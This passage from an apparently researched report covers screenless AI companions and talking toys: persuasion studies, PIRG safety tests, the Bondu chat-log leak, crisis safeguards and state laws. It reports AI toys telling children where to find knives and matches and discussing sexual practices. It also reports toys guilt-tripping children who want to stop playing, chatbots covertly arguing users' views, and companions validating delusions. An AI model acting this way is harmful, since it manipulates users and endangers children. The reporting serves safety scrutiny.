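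A companion could plausibly reinforce an owner's delusion. If she says that her neighbours are spying on her, a validating reply treats the suspicion as reasonable. The system may then save "neighbours are watching her" instead of "she believes her neighbours are watching her", and later conversations will start from that note. A pendant that records continuously might even transcribe muffled speech through a wall as words that seem to confirm the suspicion. A friend would probably notice that she was unwell, and could visit her or ring her family.

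The closest experimental evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that researchers had told to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative.

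This was persuasion, since the model was following instructions and the participants had no firm view. Being unsure about a conspiracy theory is also very different from having a delusion. The more hopeful results may still apply to companions. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, an instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened the case for the conspiracy theory, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for it. However, an instruction to be accurate may not help when the claim is about a user's neighbours, because the model cannot independently check it.

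### Why AI out-argues expert humans in text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it with an AI or a human who argued for it, then rated their agreement again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI raised agreement by about 13 or 14 points, elite competitive debaters (including four world champions) by about 8, and professional canvassers by about 7.

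In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

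This matters for a device that speaks, because speech is slow. At a typical 150 words a minute, reading out one 294-word reply would take about two minutes, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. A rough calculation shows what a spoken conversation might allow:

1. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (6.5 turns of 294 words).
2. The restricted AI wrote about 350 words (6.4 turns of 55 words).
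3. A voice that spoke for half of a 14-minute conversation would get through about 1,050 words.

A talking companion would therefore deliver roughly three times as many words as the restricted AI, but only a little over half as many as the unrestricted one. If the volume of claims persuades people, we would expect AI to be less persuasive in speech than in text, though possibly still more persuasive than a debater who has to type. This is a guess from word counts, and it leaves out any effect of the voice itself.

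When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. A companion could repeat the conversation a week later, but the study didn't test whether repetition sustains the effects.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of repeated persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general chatbot and had people use it for four weeks, then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups also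 had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their position.

Users could type or switch to a voice mode, and the main results combine the two, so they are mostly evidence about chatbots in general. The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. The campaign shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the conversation. The campaign's effect on support could easily be zero, since its plausible range runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

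In the covert group, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did mention basic income, it typically used 54 words to discuss it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

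Timing also explains part of the gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many people in the covert group had last heard the argument days or weeks earlier. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a text conversation remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded as much, it would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations, still about four times the covert effect.

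The covert group was also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, by about 0.13 points on five-point scales. So a company whose chatbot tried harder to persuade people would risk losing customers.

An always-on companion could find more openings for covert arguments. It might hear its owner complain about rent over dinner, for example, and raise the subject itself. The results are somewhat reassuring, because extra openings didn't make the covert arguments more effective. But people may trust a companion more than a chatbot they have used for a month, and the covert effect was larger among people who trusted the platform (0.060 compared with 0.021), although that difference could be due to chance.

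Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success in persuasion studies hasn't carried over to the real world. A lack of opportunities to persuade is a good explanation for politics, which most people seldom discuss with a chatbot, but a poor one for family, work and health, which people do discuss with a companion. Nadia asked about her brother without any prompting, and election results and opinion polls wouldn't show it if the pendant talked her out of ringing him again.

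### Is a voice more persuasive than text?

Spoken AI can change people's minds. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people discussed feminism aloud with a language model. Some versions of the model argued for feminism and some against it. Both moved opinion in the intended direction, but the shifts towards feminism were larger. Another version was not instructed to take a side, yet people who talked to it also became more favourable to feminism. A companion could therefore influence its owner's views even if its maker didn't intend it to.

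That experiment didn't include a text version. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested both audio and text and found that AI persuaded people in each. But only 24 people used audio, and they could see a transcript while they talked, so the results don't show which format is more persuasive or what happens without a screen. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes an experiment in which 4,300 people had phone conversations with AI agents that tried to change their political views. It compares male- and female-sounding voices, so it doesn't show whether speech is more persuasive than text either.

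Studies of product recommendations have had mixed results, and the quality of the synthetic voice may explain some of the differences. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the effect of speech as an open question and cite research on political messages in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. This evidence gives little reason to expect that a voice would make an AI much more persuasive. A large trial that randomly assigned people to hear or read the same arguments, with no transcript for the listeners, could show whether a voice makes a modest difference.

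### What a listener can't check

Even if speech is no more persuasive than text, it makes bad arguments harder to catch. Velez and colleagues' chatbot put a small marker beside each claim it had taken from the web and listed the sources below its answer. A voice device could read out the name of a source, but doing so for every claim would make conversation tedious. The device also tends to give one answer rather than the ten on a page of search results, and the listener can't glance back to check whether the second reason contradicted the first.

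Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. The same honest argument is harder to inspect when someone hears it once on a walk than when they read it at a desk, so by that definition the spoken version is a little further from ideal persuasion.

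A screen doesn't make people good at checking claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants had all the text in front of them, yet the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Rereading an answer probably helps only people who already have a reason to doubt it, so a companion that sent its sources to a phone app would help some owners and make no difference to most.

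### Shopping and spoken advertising

Amazon has the clearest commercial plans for spoken AI. It designed Alexa+ to chat, order groceries and make bookings, and in July 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that advertising could help people discover products during conversations with it. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would test labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers, and promised that they wouldn't influence what ChatGPT recommends. Neither company was describing a companion that makes paid recommendations when its owner talks about their day.

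In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people each chose one of five books. Between 22% and 61% chose a sponsored book, depending on how the system presented the options, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Few ordinary advertisements could triple a product's share of choices, although the experiment didn't test speech and choosing a book is a small decision.

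A device without a screen can't display a label below its answer to mark an advert. It could say "this is an advert" before a recommendation, change to a different voice or play a tone, but an owner who was half listening might miss any of these and would have nothing to look at afterwards. A single spoken suggestion, of a book for example, also leaves out the alternatives.

The rest is conjecture. Suppose Nadia mentions that she slept badly after the quarrel, and her pendant recommends a particular brand of herbal tea. The recommendation could be based on something from the web, or a tea company could have paid for it. It would sound the same either way, and it would come from a device that already has information about what upset her. A maker could avoid the confusion by keeping paid recommendations out of personal conversations, so that the pendant mentioned products only when she asked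 for help shopping.

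## Children and talking AI toys

AI toys are companion devices for children, and many have no screen. Nadia's neighbour's six-year-old had to ask whether hers was alive. An adult who grows fond of a talking pendant still knows it is a machine, but a child may be too young to judge what they are talking to.

Talking AI toys are already easy to buy. In November 2026 a coalition of child-safety groups counted more than 50 on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that 49% of parents in a December 2025 survey had bought an AI toy or were considering one. The survey covered 1,004 parents with children aged 8 or under.

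### From scripted dolls to language models

Talking dolls went online years before ChatGPT. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, sent a child's voice to a server while the child held down the doll's belt buckle. Software then picked the best reply from thousands of scripted lines. Today's toys instead use a language model that composes a new reply each time.

*Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the US consumer group PIRG (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), describes toys that listen in different ways. One recorded only while the user held a button. Another waited for a wake word, then kept recording for ten seconds after the user stopped speaking. A third captured speech continuously and surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation.

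The toy sends the child's speech over the internet to a model, usually one built for adults, which writes the reply. The toy company typically adapts the model by adding a written instruction to use simple language and avoid adult subjects. It may also filter the replies before the toy speaks them. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, but it lets other companies put its models in toys if they follow its rules on protecting minors.

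AI companies appear to do little checking before developers use their models in toys. *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* (da Costa) reports that in March 2026 PIRG identified more than 20 toys running on models that the AI companies themselves don't consider suitable for children. PIRG's researchers built their own teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes, and major AI companies asked developers only for an email address and a credit card.

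The child-friendly instruction can also become less effective as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions". One likely reason is that the model rereads the instruction and the conversation so far before each reply, so the instruction becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. If the instruction is 200 words long and the child and toy exchange 100 words a minute, the instruction makes up half of the text after two minutes but only about 3% after an hour. Models also tend to continue in the style of what came before, so a reply that goes slightly too far makes the next one more likely to go further.

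### PIRG's tests of Kumma and other toys

Murray and colleagues bought four toys in 2025 but could fully test only three, because the fourth kept losing its internet connection. The researchers themselves talked to the toys, setting the user's age to 5 on the two that allowed it. They asked about dangerous objects, drugs, sex, violence and religion, in short exchanges and in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, including the same three.

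| Toy | Dangerous objects it helped to find, 2025 | Adult subjects in long conversations, 2025 | Results reported in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a teddy bear (FoloToy) | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Discussed many sexual subjects in detail | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Grok, a stuffed rocket (Curio) | Plastic bags | Refused to discuss them | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
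| Miko 3, a robot with a screen (Miko) | Matches, plastic bags | Retained too little to hold a long conversation | Protested less when researchers ended a conversation |

Kumma often advised asking an adult but still answered the question. For example, it suggested looking for knives in a kitchen drawer or in a block on the countertop. When the researchers switched it to a Mistral model, it explained step by step how to light a match, so the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI's model.

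One conversation with Kumma began with the cartoon Peppa Pig and ideas for a date. After a researcher used one sexual term, Kumma explained several sexual practices and asked which sounded most fun. In longer conversations, it introduced sexual role-play scenarios that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

These tests show what a toy can say but don't measure how often children hear it. The researchers were adults looking for failures, and the toys' answers varied between attempts. A five-year-old is unlikely to use the researchers' sexual vocabulary but could easily ask where to find matches.

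Miko 3's short memory was an advantage because it gave conversations little chance to drift. The toy normally kept nothing from one prompt to the next, and its chat mode kept only a few prompts. A toy that remembers details such as a child's favourite colour is more appealing, but its maker has to keep the safeguards working for much longer.

Miko 3 also sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", a shooting game for ages 17 and over, and started talking about the game. The researchers could see the cause because the robot displays what it has heard, but a parent with a screenless toy would hear only the strange reply.

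### What FoloToy and OpenAI did next

The day after PIRG published its 2025 report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund told supporters that FoloToy had stopped selling all its AI toys. FoloToy changed its bear, Kumma, after an internal safety audit (Combs, 2025), and the bear was back on sale by December. PIRG found that it no longer gave instructions for lighting matches or discussed sexual practices, and the 2026 tests suggest that the improvement lasted.

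Other companies have done worse. Alilo markets its plastic bunny for children as young as 3. After the bunny gave PIRG's researchers sexually explicit answers, Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed review" in December 2025, but the toy gave explicit answers again in 2026. The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, also gave explicit answers and listed ten places to look for knives. Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations continued. Kumma no longer fails in this way, so such failures are avoidable even in long conversations, but parents can't tell from the box which companies have fixed the problem.

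### When a child wants to stop playing

Some toys discouraged PIRG's researchers from leaving. Miko 3 sometimes accepted a goodbye, but at other times replied, "I'll stay with you as long as you want me to". When asked how it would feel if the user left, it answered that it would be "very sad". When a researcher wanted to go and play with friends, it played a nursery-rhyme video. Grok once responded to a goodbye with "Bummer" and suggested doing something fun instead. Kumma accepted goodbyes more readily, though it had other failings.

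These replies resemble the needy and restraining ones that kept adults chatting a little longer in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments. PIRG didn't test children, so we don't know whether a five-year-old would stay longer, feel guilty or walk off. Miko 3's improvement in 2026 suggests that talking toys don't need to protest.

When an AI toy says it is sad, a child may believe it. Developmental psychologists have found that many young children think voice assistants such as Alexa have thoughts and feelings. Children also pretend that ordinary dolls have feelings, but they decide when the doll is sad and when it cheers up. An AI toy can say it is sad just as the child wants to leave. That could make the child feel responsible for the toy, as some owners felt for their Tamagotchis. It could also make losing the toy more upsetting if the company closes, as Moxie's maker did.

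### How young children talk to an AI toy

In a year-long project, University of Cambridge researchers observed children aged three to five using Gabbo, a screenless soft toy from Curio that uses an OpenAI chatbot, according to UNB's *AI toys risks*. Two foundations funded the work, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*.

The children often struggled to hold a conversation with Gabbo. It didn't recognise interruptions or distinguish a child's voice from an adult's, so it could treat a parent's remark from across the room as part of the game. A full-duplex model might handle interruptions better, but telling speakers apart is a separate problem.

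Gabbo had more trouble responding to children's feelings. When a three-year-old told the toy about feeling sad, it called itself "a happy little bot" and changed the subject, according to UNB. Dezeen (2026) reports that a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", and DESIblitz quotes the end of the toy's answer: "Let me know how you would like to proceed." That sounds like a safety notice written for adults, and a filter may have mistaken affection for something inappropriate. If so, Gabbo's problem was the opposite of Kumma's. A company that tightens its filters to block sexual conversations also has to check that the toy still responds kindly to affection.

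Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, warned that a child could be left without comfort from either the toy or an adult. This matters most if the child talks to the toy instead of to a parent. A parent in the room could hear the child say "I'm sad" and put the toy aside.

The toy also blocked social and pretend play. When a child hands an ordinary bear an imaginary cup of tea, the child decides that the bear drinks it. A talking bear might reply that it can't drink, or suggest a quiz, and the child then has to fit the game around that reply. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) similarly argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy".

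CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), from a Cambridge research centre, says that AI toys could support young children's language and communication. But observations of one toy can't show whether children learn more words than they would without it, or whether its awkward replies do lasting harm.

### The Bondu leak

Children tell toys things they might not tell a stranger, and companies sometimes protect those conversations badly. In January 2026 the security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis reported that Bondu, which makes AI stuffed animals, had left more than 50,000 chat logs on a web portal. Anyone with a Gmail account could log in and read them, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026).

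The portal also gave access to children's names, birth dates, family details and preferences, as HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports. A stranger could have used this information to win a child's trust. Bondu closed the portal quickly and said it had found no evidence that anyone except the two researchers had exploited the opening.

Fixing the portal left open who inside the company should be able to read the conversations. In a letter to Bondu, Senator Maggie Hassan quoted a statement that the whole team shared customer support work, "so they all had access". The leaked conversations were text transcripts, so a promise to delete audio wouldn't have prevented the leak. Audio carries an extra risk because scammers can use a recording to clone a child's voice and convince parents that the child has been kidnapped.

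### Privacy rules for children's speech

In the US, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services aimed at children to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information, including voice recordings, from a child under 13. A narrow exception covers audio that a company uses only to answer a child's request and then deletes immediately, but a company whose toy builds up memories of its owner would need consent. The FTC relied on COPPA in its 2023 case over children's Alexa recordings.

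Consent works poorly for a toy that continuously captures what happens around it. The parent who sets it up can consent for their own child, but not for a friend who comes to play. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the Ropet Kamomo robotic pet, like Curio's rocket, listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on. The Kamomo also took unexpected photos of a researcher, even in a "Minor Mode" that its maker claims prevents new photos.

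The GDPR covers recordings and transcripts of children in the EU. When an online service for children relies on consent, a parent must consent for any child below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* describes the EU's AI Act as banning "voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children". The ban would cover a toy that dared a child to light a match. It is less clear that it would cover Kumma's advice on where to find matches, because the Act's rule against exploiting children's age requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

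### California and New York pause sales

California's proposed pause on chatbot toys is now law, and New York has passed one too.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 10, 2026 | November 24, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2027 | February 22, 2027 |
| Ends | January 1, 2031 | After five years |
| Toys covered | For children under 16 | For children aged 12 and under |
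| Penalty | Civil liability, as for companion-chatbot operators | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation |

*Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026) reports the New York penalty, and *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) gives the laws' start dates. Both laws take effect after the Christmas shopping season.

California's law, which GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces, bans making or selling a toy that contains a "companion chatbot", defined as a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several interactions. The maker of a toy that erases its memory when the child switches it off could argue that the toy doesn't meet this definition. The law also exempts a stand-alone speaker that acts as a voice assistant, provided it doesn't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses.

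A product counts as a toy if its maker designs, markets or manufactures it for younger children's play, even if the box says "16+". This matters because the coalition found many Amazon listings that promoted toys for children as young as 3 while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. A pendant made for adults isn't a toy under this definition, even if a child talks to it.

New York's pause is meant to give officials time for research. An interagency task force will study the toys' effects on children, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate*. Under an earlier version of the bill, the task force would have examined security and whether the toys push subscriptions. The subscription question would be relevant to Miko 3, which gave PIRG's researchers prompts that opened paid content. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on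 AI toys* reports that a Maryland bill died and a federal one has been introduced.

Retailers have acted faster than lawmakers. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had flagged. By early December, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Miko and Curio, and it now requires AI toy brands to get approval before selling. The campaign group Fairplay says Amazon missed a few toys, and AI companions for adults are still on sale there.

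### The makers' case

Makers can reasonably argue that a talking toy is better than a tablet because it leaves a child's hands and eyes free, answers endless questions and gives practice in speaking. Miko told Giella that its robot beats leading general-purpose models in the company's own child-safety tests, and that it has a privacy certification. Neither the test results nor the certification shows that children benefit from using the robot. Curio supports clearer industry standards and independent evaluation.

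The language argument has the most support. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which talking to a chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. But a companion toy, unlike a lesson, has no teacher, set subject or fixed end. The study is a reason to try toys limited to language learning, but it doesn't show that a three-year-old needs a GPT-4o companion.

Whether screen-free play is an advantage depends on what the toy replaces. An hour with a talking bear may well be better than an hour of videos, but is probably no better than an hour with a sibling. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews children's media, recommends no AI toys for children aged 5 and under and extreme caution for those aged 6 to 12. Its advice for the youngest children seems sensible, because nobody has shown a benefit that would justify the risks found so far.

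Researchers could use the pauses to study how talking toys affect children. They could randomly assign families a talking toy or the same toy with its chatbot switched off, then compare the children's vocabulary, pretend play and time with other people after several months. Parents would need to be nearby during the sessions, and the toy would need to pass tests of how it behaves in long conversations before any child used it.

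## Safeguards and legal duties when there is no screen

A toy or pendant can pass every test before it goes on sale and still say something harmful in a real conversation. If a phone app does this, it can hide the reply and show a helpline on the screen. A device without a display has to retract the reply and give the helpline using only sound.

### What happens when a spoken conversation turns dangerous

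OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes safeguards for the company's full-duplex voice model. Software checks both what the user says and what the model generates while the conversation is still going on. Suppose Nadia's pendant worked the same way, and she said late one evening that she didn't see the point of any of it:

1. One check looks for signs of danger in what she said. Her words are ambiguous, since she might only mean her job search.
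2. The model starts to reply, and another check follows the reply as the model generates it.
3. If either check finds a possible problem, the system can steer the reply in a safer direction or interrupt it.
4. It can also play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text.
5. In higher-risk cases, it can end the conversation.

Timing is the hard part of checking speech for harm, because a device can't take back a word it has spoken. At 150 words a minute, a device that doesn't wait for a two-second check could say five harmful words before the check finishes. Holding speech back for two seconds gives the check time to finish, but it also delays every harmless reply, and the conversation loses the quick timing that makes a full-duplex voice pleasant.

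Waiting also gives the check more context. "You should end it" could be advice about a job, a relationship or suicide. A system that interrupted after those four words would cut off a lot of good advice, but one that waited for the rest of the sentence might let the user hear something dangerous. A sensible compromise would be to delay the reply only when the user's own words suggest danger, since a pause seems natural after a serious remark. OpenAI doesn't report how long its checks take or how often they miss harmful content.

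The threshold for stepping in also matters, because a stricter check raises fewer false alarms but can miss more real emergencies. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is in real danger in 100 of every 100,000 conversations. A check that caught 90% of these but also reacted to 1% of the rest would step in 1,089 times and be right 90 times. A stricter check might react to only 0.1% of harmless conversations, cutting false alarms from 999 to about 100, but if it caught only 70% of the real cases, it would miss 30 instead of 10. A pendant that records continuously would be more prone to false alarms, because it also picks up television dramas and other people's troubles.

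### What replaces a helpline on the screen?

OpenAI says it adapted ChatGPT's crisis support, including its helpline information, for voice. On a phone or computer, ChatGPT can say a helpline number and display it at the same time, but a speaker without a screen needs another way to convey the number.

The simplest way for a device without a screen to give someone a crisis line number is to say it aloud. The US number, 988, is short enough to remember, and the device can repeat it. However, someone in distress may not take it in and would still have to find a phone. Sending the number to the owner's phone helps only if the phone is nearby. Offering to place the call would probably be better, because the owner would only have to say yes.

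A spoken crisis message can also reveal a private remark to everyone in the room, which could be dangerous for someone who lives with a controlling partner. The device could first ask whether it is a good time to talk about something private.

It is riskier for an assistant to end a conversation on a speaker than on a phone. A ChatGPT user still has the app and any resources it has displayed, but a speaker leaves nothing to refer back to once it stops talking. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its system would end a conversation with someone who is suicidal. A device without a screen should end such a conversation only after connecting the user to a human.

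### GPT-Live's safety scores

A voice-native evaluation tests a model with spoken input instead of typed prompts. OpenAI ran two on GPT-Live. One used real recordings from people who had agreed to share them. The other used prompts generated from OpenAI's safety policies and converted into synthetic speech.

A score of 0.90 appears to mean that 90% of replies were acceptable under OpenAI's policies, which is how OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines a similar measure. The table compares GPT-Live-1, the version for paying users, with the older Advanced Voice Mode.

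| Subject | Real prompts, older voice | Real prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, older voice | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

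On the real prompts, unacceptable replies about self-harm fell from 11% to 4%, while those about emotional reliance rose from 12% to 18%. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its older voice models had handled poorly, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use, where most conversations are much easier.

Choosing the prompts this way also favours the new model. If a company tests a second model on prompts that the first handled badly, the second will tend to score better even if it is no safer overall, because it makes different mistakes. Despite this advantage, GPT-Live-1 scored lower than the older model on one subject in the real-prompt test, emotional reliance.

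OpenAI notes that the drop from 0.88 to 0.82 isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two models are equally safe. The test probably had a few hundred prompts on the subject at most, since a drop this size would be significant in a larger test. With 200 prompts, for example, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 1.

The emotional-reliance score instead rose sharply on the synthetic prompts. OpenAI attributes this to synthetic prompts containing clear, deliberate risks, whereas real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories and include repeated attempts to push the model off course. That explanation fits emotional reliance well, because a model can easily learn to respond carefully to "You're the only one I can talk to", but detecting that someone has said goodnight to the same voice every evening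 for two months is harder. The second situation will be more common with a companion device.

Free users get a smaller model, GPT-Live-1 mini, by default. It scored 0.78 on the real emotional-reliance prompts, the same as its predecessor.

### Does grading from transcripts miss tone?

These tests may miss tone of voice in two ways. For the real prompts, OpenAI transcribes the recording, generates the model's response and then evaluates it. The system card doesn't make clear whether the model receives the original audio or only the transcript. If the model receives only the transcript, the test leaves out crying, slurred speech or long silences that would worry a listener. The synthetic test gives the model audio, but the synthetic voice may not sound distressed when it reads a desperate sentence.

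The grader may also miss the tone of the reply. "I'll always be here for you" might pass as text but encourage reliance when a voice says it slowly and tenderly. People judge the same reply differently when they hear it than when they read it, so reading a transcript can't fully replace listening.

OpenAI also had testers try to make the models misbehave, including with child-like voices and conversations about emotional reliance. After the early rounds, it concentrated on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It says later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust, but it published no figures from this testing and no separate score for the live checks that interrupt speech.

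The closest comparison for text is from October 2025, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. On difficult text prompts, scores rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health. They rose less for self-harm intent (0.874 to 0.933) and self-harm instructions (0.805 to 0.890).

The scores of 0.976 for text and 0.82 for voice come from different sets of prompts, and OpenAI chose each set because a different group of older models had handled it poorly. The gap between the scores therefore doesn't show that text is safer. A fair comparison would give one model the same conversations in speech and in text, then have people listen to the spoken replies. The text results do suggest that targeted training can greatly improve replies about emotional reliance.

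### Disclosures and break reminders

A device can say "I'm an AI" in about a second, so disclosure works well by voice. New York's rule on AI companions, *Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025), lets a company give the notice "either verbally or in writing". A spoken notice is safer for a pendant, because its owner may not open the phone app for days.

New York requires the notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. State lawmaker Alex Bores told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*) that the reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' research felt less lonely even when they knew they were talking to an AI, and Replika users still expect to mourn their chatbots. A reminder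 therefore shouldn't take away the comfort, but it may not do much to prevent attachment.

The three-hour rule is also hard to apply to a device that is never closed. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that the law doesn't define when one interaction ends and the next begins. If Nadia wears her pendant from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m. and the whole day counts as one interaction, she should hear five notices, but if each short chat counts separately, she would hear one.

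If reminders are required only after three unbroken hours of conversation, they would rarely reach anyone. Even the heaviest user in the 28-day ChatGPT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day. It would make more sense for a companion device to base reminders on the total minutes of conversation in a day.

A spoken suggestion to take a break is harder to overlook than a written one, but it comes from the same voice the owner enjoys talking to. It achieves little unless the device also pauses its unprompted messages.

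### Age checks and parental alerts

Age checks work poorly on a device that several people can talk to. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes California's new system for phones, in which the operating system will ask for the user's age at account setup and then send apps a signal for one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A pendant that connects through an app could use this signal, but it would get the age of the phone's owner, so a six-year-old talking to an adult's pendant would count as an adult.

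The device could instead estimate age from the speaker's voice. That would cover visiting children, but it would mean analysing everyone nearby, and some adults sound young. The estimate would be more useful for deciding when the device should reply more cautiously than for proving anyone's age.

Parental alerts don't depend on the device having a screen, because they go to the parent's phone. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when there are signs of possible self-harm. The usefulness of these alerts depends on how well the system detects danger and works out who spoke. A false alert about a line from a film would frighten a parent, and after several of those the parent might ignore a real one. A lonely adult usually has nobody to receive such alerts, although a device could let its owner choose a friend to contact.

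### Transcripts and mute switches

A screenless device can offer a transcript only through another device, such as a phone. The transcript would let Nadia check what the pendant had advised her to do, or let a parent see why a toy had upset a child. It would also include the words of friends who never agreed to be recorded. Storing only the device's replies would reduce that problem, though a reply can repeat what a friend said. A transcript also does not guarantee that anyone will catch a mistake, as Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments showed.

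A hardware mute switch, which physically cuts off the microphone, suits a screenless device better than any of the other safeguards. The owner can feel the switch's position, and it keeps working if the software fails. But it only helps if owners use it, and Lau and colleagues found that smart speaker owners rarely used their privacy controls. A muted companion also can't detect a call for help, so someone who relies on it for emergencies needs another way to get help.

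### When does a speaker count as a companion chatbot?

Four state laws set the main duties for companion devices in California and New York.

| Law | Who is protected | Main duties | Takes effect | Penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | All users | Disclose the AI if people could be misled; have a crisis protocol | January 1, 2026 | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
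| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Under 18s | Check ages; limit memory, notifications and time; provide crisis support | January 1, 2027, but mostly July 1 | Up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation |
| New York, AI companion law | All users | Give regular notices that the companion isn't human; have a crisis protocol | November 2025 | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, unsafe features law | Under 18s | Check ages; avoid 12 categories of features | January 1, 2027 | Up to $25,000 per violation |

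The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot much as the state's toy law does, by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes a stand-alone speaker with a voice-activated assistant only if the assistant neither sustains a relationship across interactions nor produces replies likely to cause an emotional response. Short summaries often make this exclusion sound broader than it is.

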